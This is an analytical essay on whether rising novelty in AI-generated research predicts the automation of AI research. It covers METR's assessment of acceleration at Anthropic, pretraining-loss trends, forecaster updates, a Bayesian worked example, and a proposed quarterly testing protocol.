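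A laboratory does not necessarily need AI with unusual ideas, either. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. A company with cheap AI labour could generate thousands of ordinary ideas, use a model to pick the promising ones, and test those. It might progress rapidly even if each idea were an obvious next step.

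Finally, novelty in one field may not carry over to another. METR looked for changes of pace in public records of discoveries and found large differences between fields:

- In computer security, discoveries had accelerated sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026.
- In mathematics, discoveries had probably accelerated, although METR found this hard to measure. Monthly preprints in combinatorics nearly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but more papers need not mean more discoveries.
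- In seven series on the efficiency of algorithms, METR found no clear acceleration. AI had made five contributions to a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

The third group is the closest to AI research, so a forecaster who extrapolated from mathematics would have expected an acceleration that didn't appear in the public record. METR points out that companies may be keeping their discoveries about AI secret. Anthropic also limited how much its public model Fable 5 would help develop frontier language models, so tests of that model could understate what Anthropic's own staff can do with AI.

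A flat series doesn't rule out a large advance either. One of the seven series tracked the best proved exponent for matrix multiplication, which determines how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the exponent by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.3713. OpenAI's October release then lowered it to about 2.25, a change roughly fifty times as large, with no sign of it in the series up to August.

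The case against using measured novelty to predict a speed-up in research is stronger than the case for it, because better engineering alone can make research faster. It is still unknown whether AI would produce novel work before it could replace the best researchers, since nobody has yet automated the whole job.

### What the evidence suggested in January 2026

The record from 2026 allows a rough test of how much advance warning measured novelty gives of the automation of research. An observer in January who had only the evidence on novelty would have known that Google's Gemini study had just found only a handful of minor new results among 700 Erdős problems. Terence Tao had also observed that the results with the least human help tended to be the easiest or least novel. In the follow-up to the best-known blind comparison of AI and human research ideas, the AI ideas had lost their lead once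 people tested them.

In the autumn, AI systems proved the Unique Games Conjecture and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A sensible forecast beforehand would have been more minor results, with people still doing most of the work on anything significant. That forecast would have been badly wrong about mathematics, even though mathematics was the field with the best evidence on novelty.

The observer would also have had little reason to expect what METR found inside Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into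 a 1.7-fold speed-up of progress due to AI. They stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power, which more productive employees don't supply.

AI's share of the coding would have been a better guide to the direction. But high use of AI doesn't show how much faster research goes, and the direct evidence on that was poor. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

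Professional forecasters, who relied mostly on other indicators, were surprised too. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. But by April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Yet in August even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and noted that an Anthropic system card had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's report.

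The timing suggests that novelty and the speed-up rose together. METR thought that AI had probably contributed less than other factors to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. One version of Lifland and colleagues' calculation assumes that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, when OpenAI announced the unit distance result, the first widely admired AI proof. If that assumption is about right, AI was already speeding up research slightly when the proof appeared.

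This single episode proves very little, because even an indicator that is right four times out of five is sometimes wrong. The result also depends on the starting date. An observer in August would have seen OpenAI's *Ten advances* and might well have expected more breakthroughs by October. The novelty evidence came mainly from mathematics, while the speed-up was in AI research. The strictest target, AI that replaces the best researchers, hasn't been reached, so nobody can say yet what comes before it.

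Even the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in reasoning, and nobody attributed that to AI doing the research. Anthropic's similar acceleration in late 2025 may come from the same advance, made later. If so, there was much less research automation for any indicator to predict.

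### Other indicators

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, including test scores, staff surveys, the time researchers spend on different tasks, headcount, and computing's share of research spending. None measures novelty. The closest is the first, AI performance on research tasks, which is meant to include generating and choosing ideas. They note that existing tests mostly cover software engineering, and they call for more tests that cover ideas. A good novelty measure could help with such tests.

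They describe these tests as leading indicators of AI's *potential* to do research. Rising scores show that automation is getting closer but not how far away it is. Most of their other metrics record automation as it happens. A company whose spending shifts from salaries to computing may already have automated some work, or may only have bought more chips.

Pretraining loss is a more recent candidate. It measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Perplexity, a related quantity, is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures for 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code, and argued that companies should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration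 in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

AI speeding up research could explain this steep fall, but so could more ordinary causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then released a model that combined two years of research. The fall could therefore reflect the release of accumulated human work, followed by a rapid increase in computing power. Better data is another possible cause. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025.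 Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI says that the test sample is small.

Loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, largely because of o3's additional training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits. Broader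 capability indices don't show the same break in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which a test of single predictions can't detect.

The Remote Labor Index, introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. It is more realistic than an exam because it tests whole paid projects. But most freelance projects aren't research, and an agent could complete one perfectly without discovering anything.

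The AI Futures Project's November update makes several extrapolations from staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated different tasks, and estimates of "research taste", the skill of choosing promising directions. Most of the resulting dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher fall between February 2027 and mid-2028. Research taste is the closest of these inputs to novelty, but it concerns which ideas work rather than which are new. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's report influenced the update most and several inputs come from one company.

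Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe one of the group's extrapolation methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They take the speed-up that AI gives software engineers, subtract 1, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If the speed-up is 1.5 today and the remainder doubles every six months, the remainder grows from 0.5 to 4 in 18 months, for a speed-up of 5. The forecast's accuracy depends on the starting figure, which often comes from the engineers themselves. In *wunan's Shortform*, wunan cites an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2 and a mean above 3, and suspects that these figures are inflated.

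The table compares the indicators on three questions. The answers are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Indicator | Measures research automation? | Changes before it? | Resists gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | No, only the ability to do parts of it | Probably | Poorly, since tasks leak into training data |
| Staff surveys | Partly, as staff perceive it | No | Poorly, since staff may exaggerate |
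| Pretraining loss | No | Possibly | Poorly, if a company trains on text like the test sample |
| Remote Labor Index | No, it covers other work | Unclear | Better than an exam, if the projects stay private |
| METR's assessment | Yes, as a speed-up | No | Fairly well, though the company controls access |
| AI Futures Project's extrapolations | Yes, as a forecast | By design | Only as well as their inputs |
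| Novelty of AI output | No | Not so far | Poorly, if companies choose what to publish |

METR's assessment comes closest to measuring a target, but it is expensive and hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. Novelty scores are an indirect signal of automation, and Sarma and colleagues warn that outsiders who infer automation from indirect signals will get far less reliable results than the companies could.

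### How much a rise in novelty should change a forecast

An invented example shows how strongly a rise in measured novelty supports a forecast of automation. A forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will be able to replace the best AI researchers within two years. If that is going to happen, the forecaster sees an 80% chance that measured novelty will rise this year. If it isn't, the forecaster puts the chance of a rise at 50%, because novelty could rise for other reasons, such as AI getting better at mathematics alone.

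Novelty then rises. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.24 / 0.59 = 0.41

The forecast rises only from 30% to 41%, because an increase in novelty was quite likely in either case. If novelty had not increased, the forecast would have fallen to 0.06/0.41, or about 15%, so the lack of an increase would be more informative in this example.

Errors in the measure make a rise even weaker evidence. If selective publication and other artefacts gave the score a 70% chance of rising even when automation was far off, a rise would lift the forecast to just 33%. A signal that still appeared 80% of the time when automation was near, but only 10% of the time when it was far off, would raise the forecast to 77%. A forecaster should therefore put more effort into ruling out false rises than into detecting every true one.

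Combining several weak signals helps only if they are independent. Five independent signals as informative as the first would raise a 30% forecast to about 82%. But scores for new phrases, text distance and expert ratings could all rise because one company released a large batch of papers. Counting them as separate evidence would then make the forecaster much too confident.

### A usable indicator

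A better indicator would test novelty in AI research itself, under conditions the forecaster controls. The difficulties METR lists include choosing significant problems, keeping the answers out of training data, accounting for the computing power spent on each attempt, and separating the model's work from that of the surrounding software and experts. The following protocol addresses most of them.

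1. **Fresh problems.** Every three months, the testers draw 100 open questions at random from AI papers published after the training data of every tested system ended. The questions must be ones that a small experiment or a proof can settle.
2. **A fixed protocol.** Each system gets the same tools, budget and number of attempts. The testers keep every output, including the failures.
3. **Correctness first.** The testers rerun the experiments or check the proofs, and discard results that fail.
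4. **Attribution to prior work.** Experts with search tools apply the patent examiner's two tests to each surviving result. They cite the earlier passage for any result they call known, and separately record obvious combinations of known work.
5. **Recorded autonomy.** A log shows who chose the approach, corrected mistakes and decided that the work was finished.

The score is the share of all 100 questions for which the system, working alone, produced a correct result that is neither known nor an obvious combination of known results. A company can't raise this score by making more attempts and publishing the best. The testers would need access to the models companies use internally, because public versions may refuse some tasks or perform worse on them.

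A hundred questions a round would be enough to detect only large changes. If the score doubled from 10% to 20%, the difference would be about twice its standard error, just enough to distinguish it from chance. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% equally well would take nearly 350 questions a round. The protocol also doesn't test whether a system can choose its own questions, which it must eventually do to replace researchers. A second set of trials could test this by having experts rate the significance of both the questions each system chooses and its answers.

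The last requirement is a forecast registered in advance. Before each round, the forecaster publishes two probabilities for the same event, one that ignores the novelty score and one that depends on it, and states how the score will change the second. The event should be something outsiders can settle within a year or two, such as an independent assessor finding that AI has tripled the pace of research at a named company.

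Suppose the forecast that uses novelty is 41% and the one that doesn't is 30%. A standard penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, the forecast that uses novelty gets a penalty of 0.35 and the other gets 0.49. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.17 and 0.09. Novelty is worth tracking if forecasts that use it have a lower average penalty over many events, at different companies and in different fields.

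There may be too little time to learn whether measured novelty predicts the automation of AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A quarterly series of novelty measurements that began in January 2027 would produce four readings by the end of that year. Experiments take longer in biology and materials science, so there may be more time in those fields to find out whether novelty rises before automation does.
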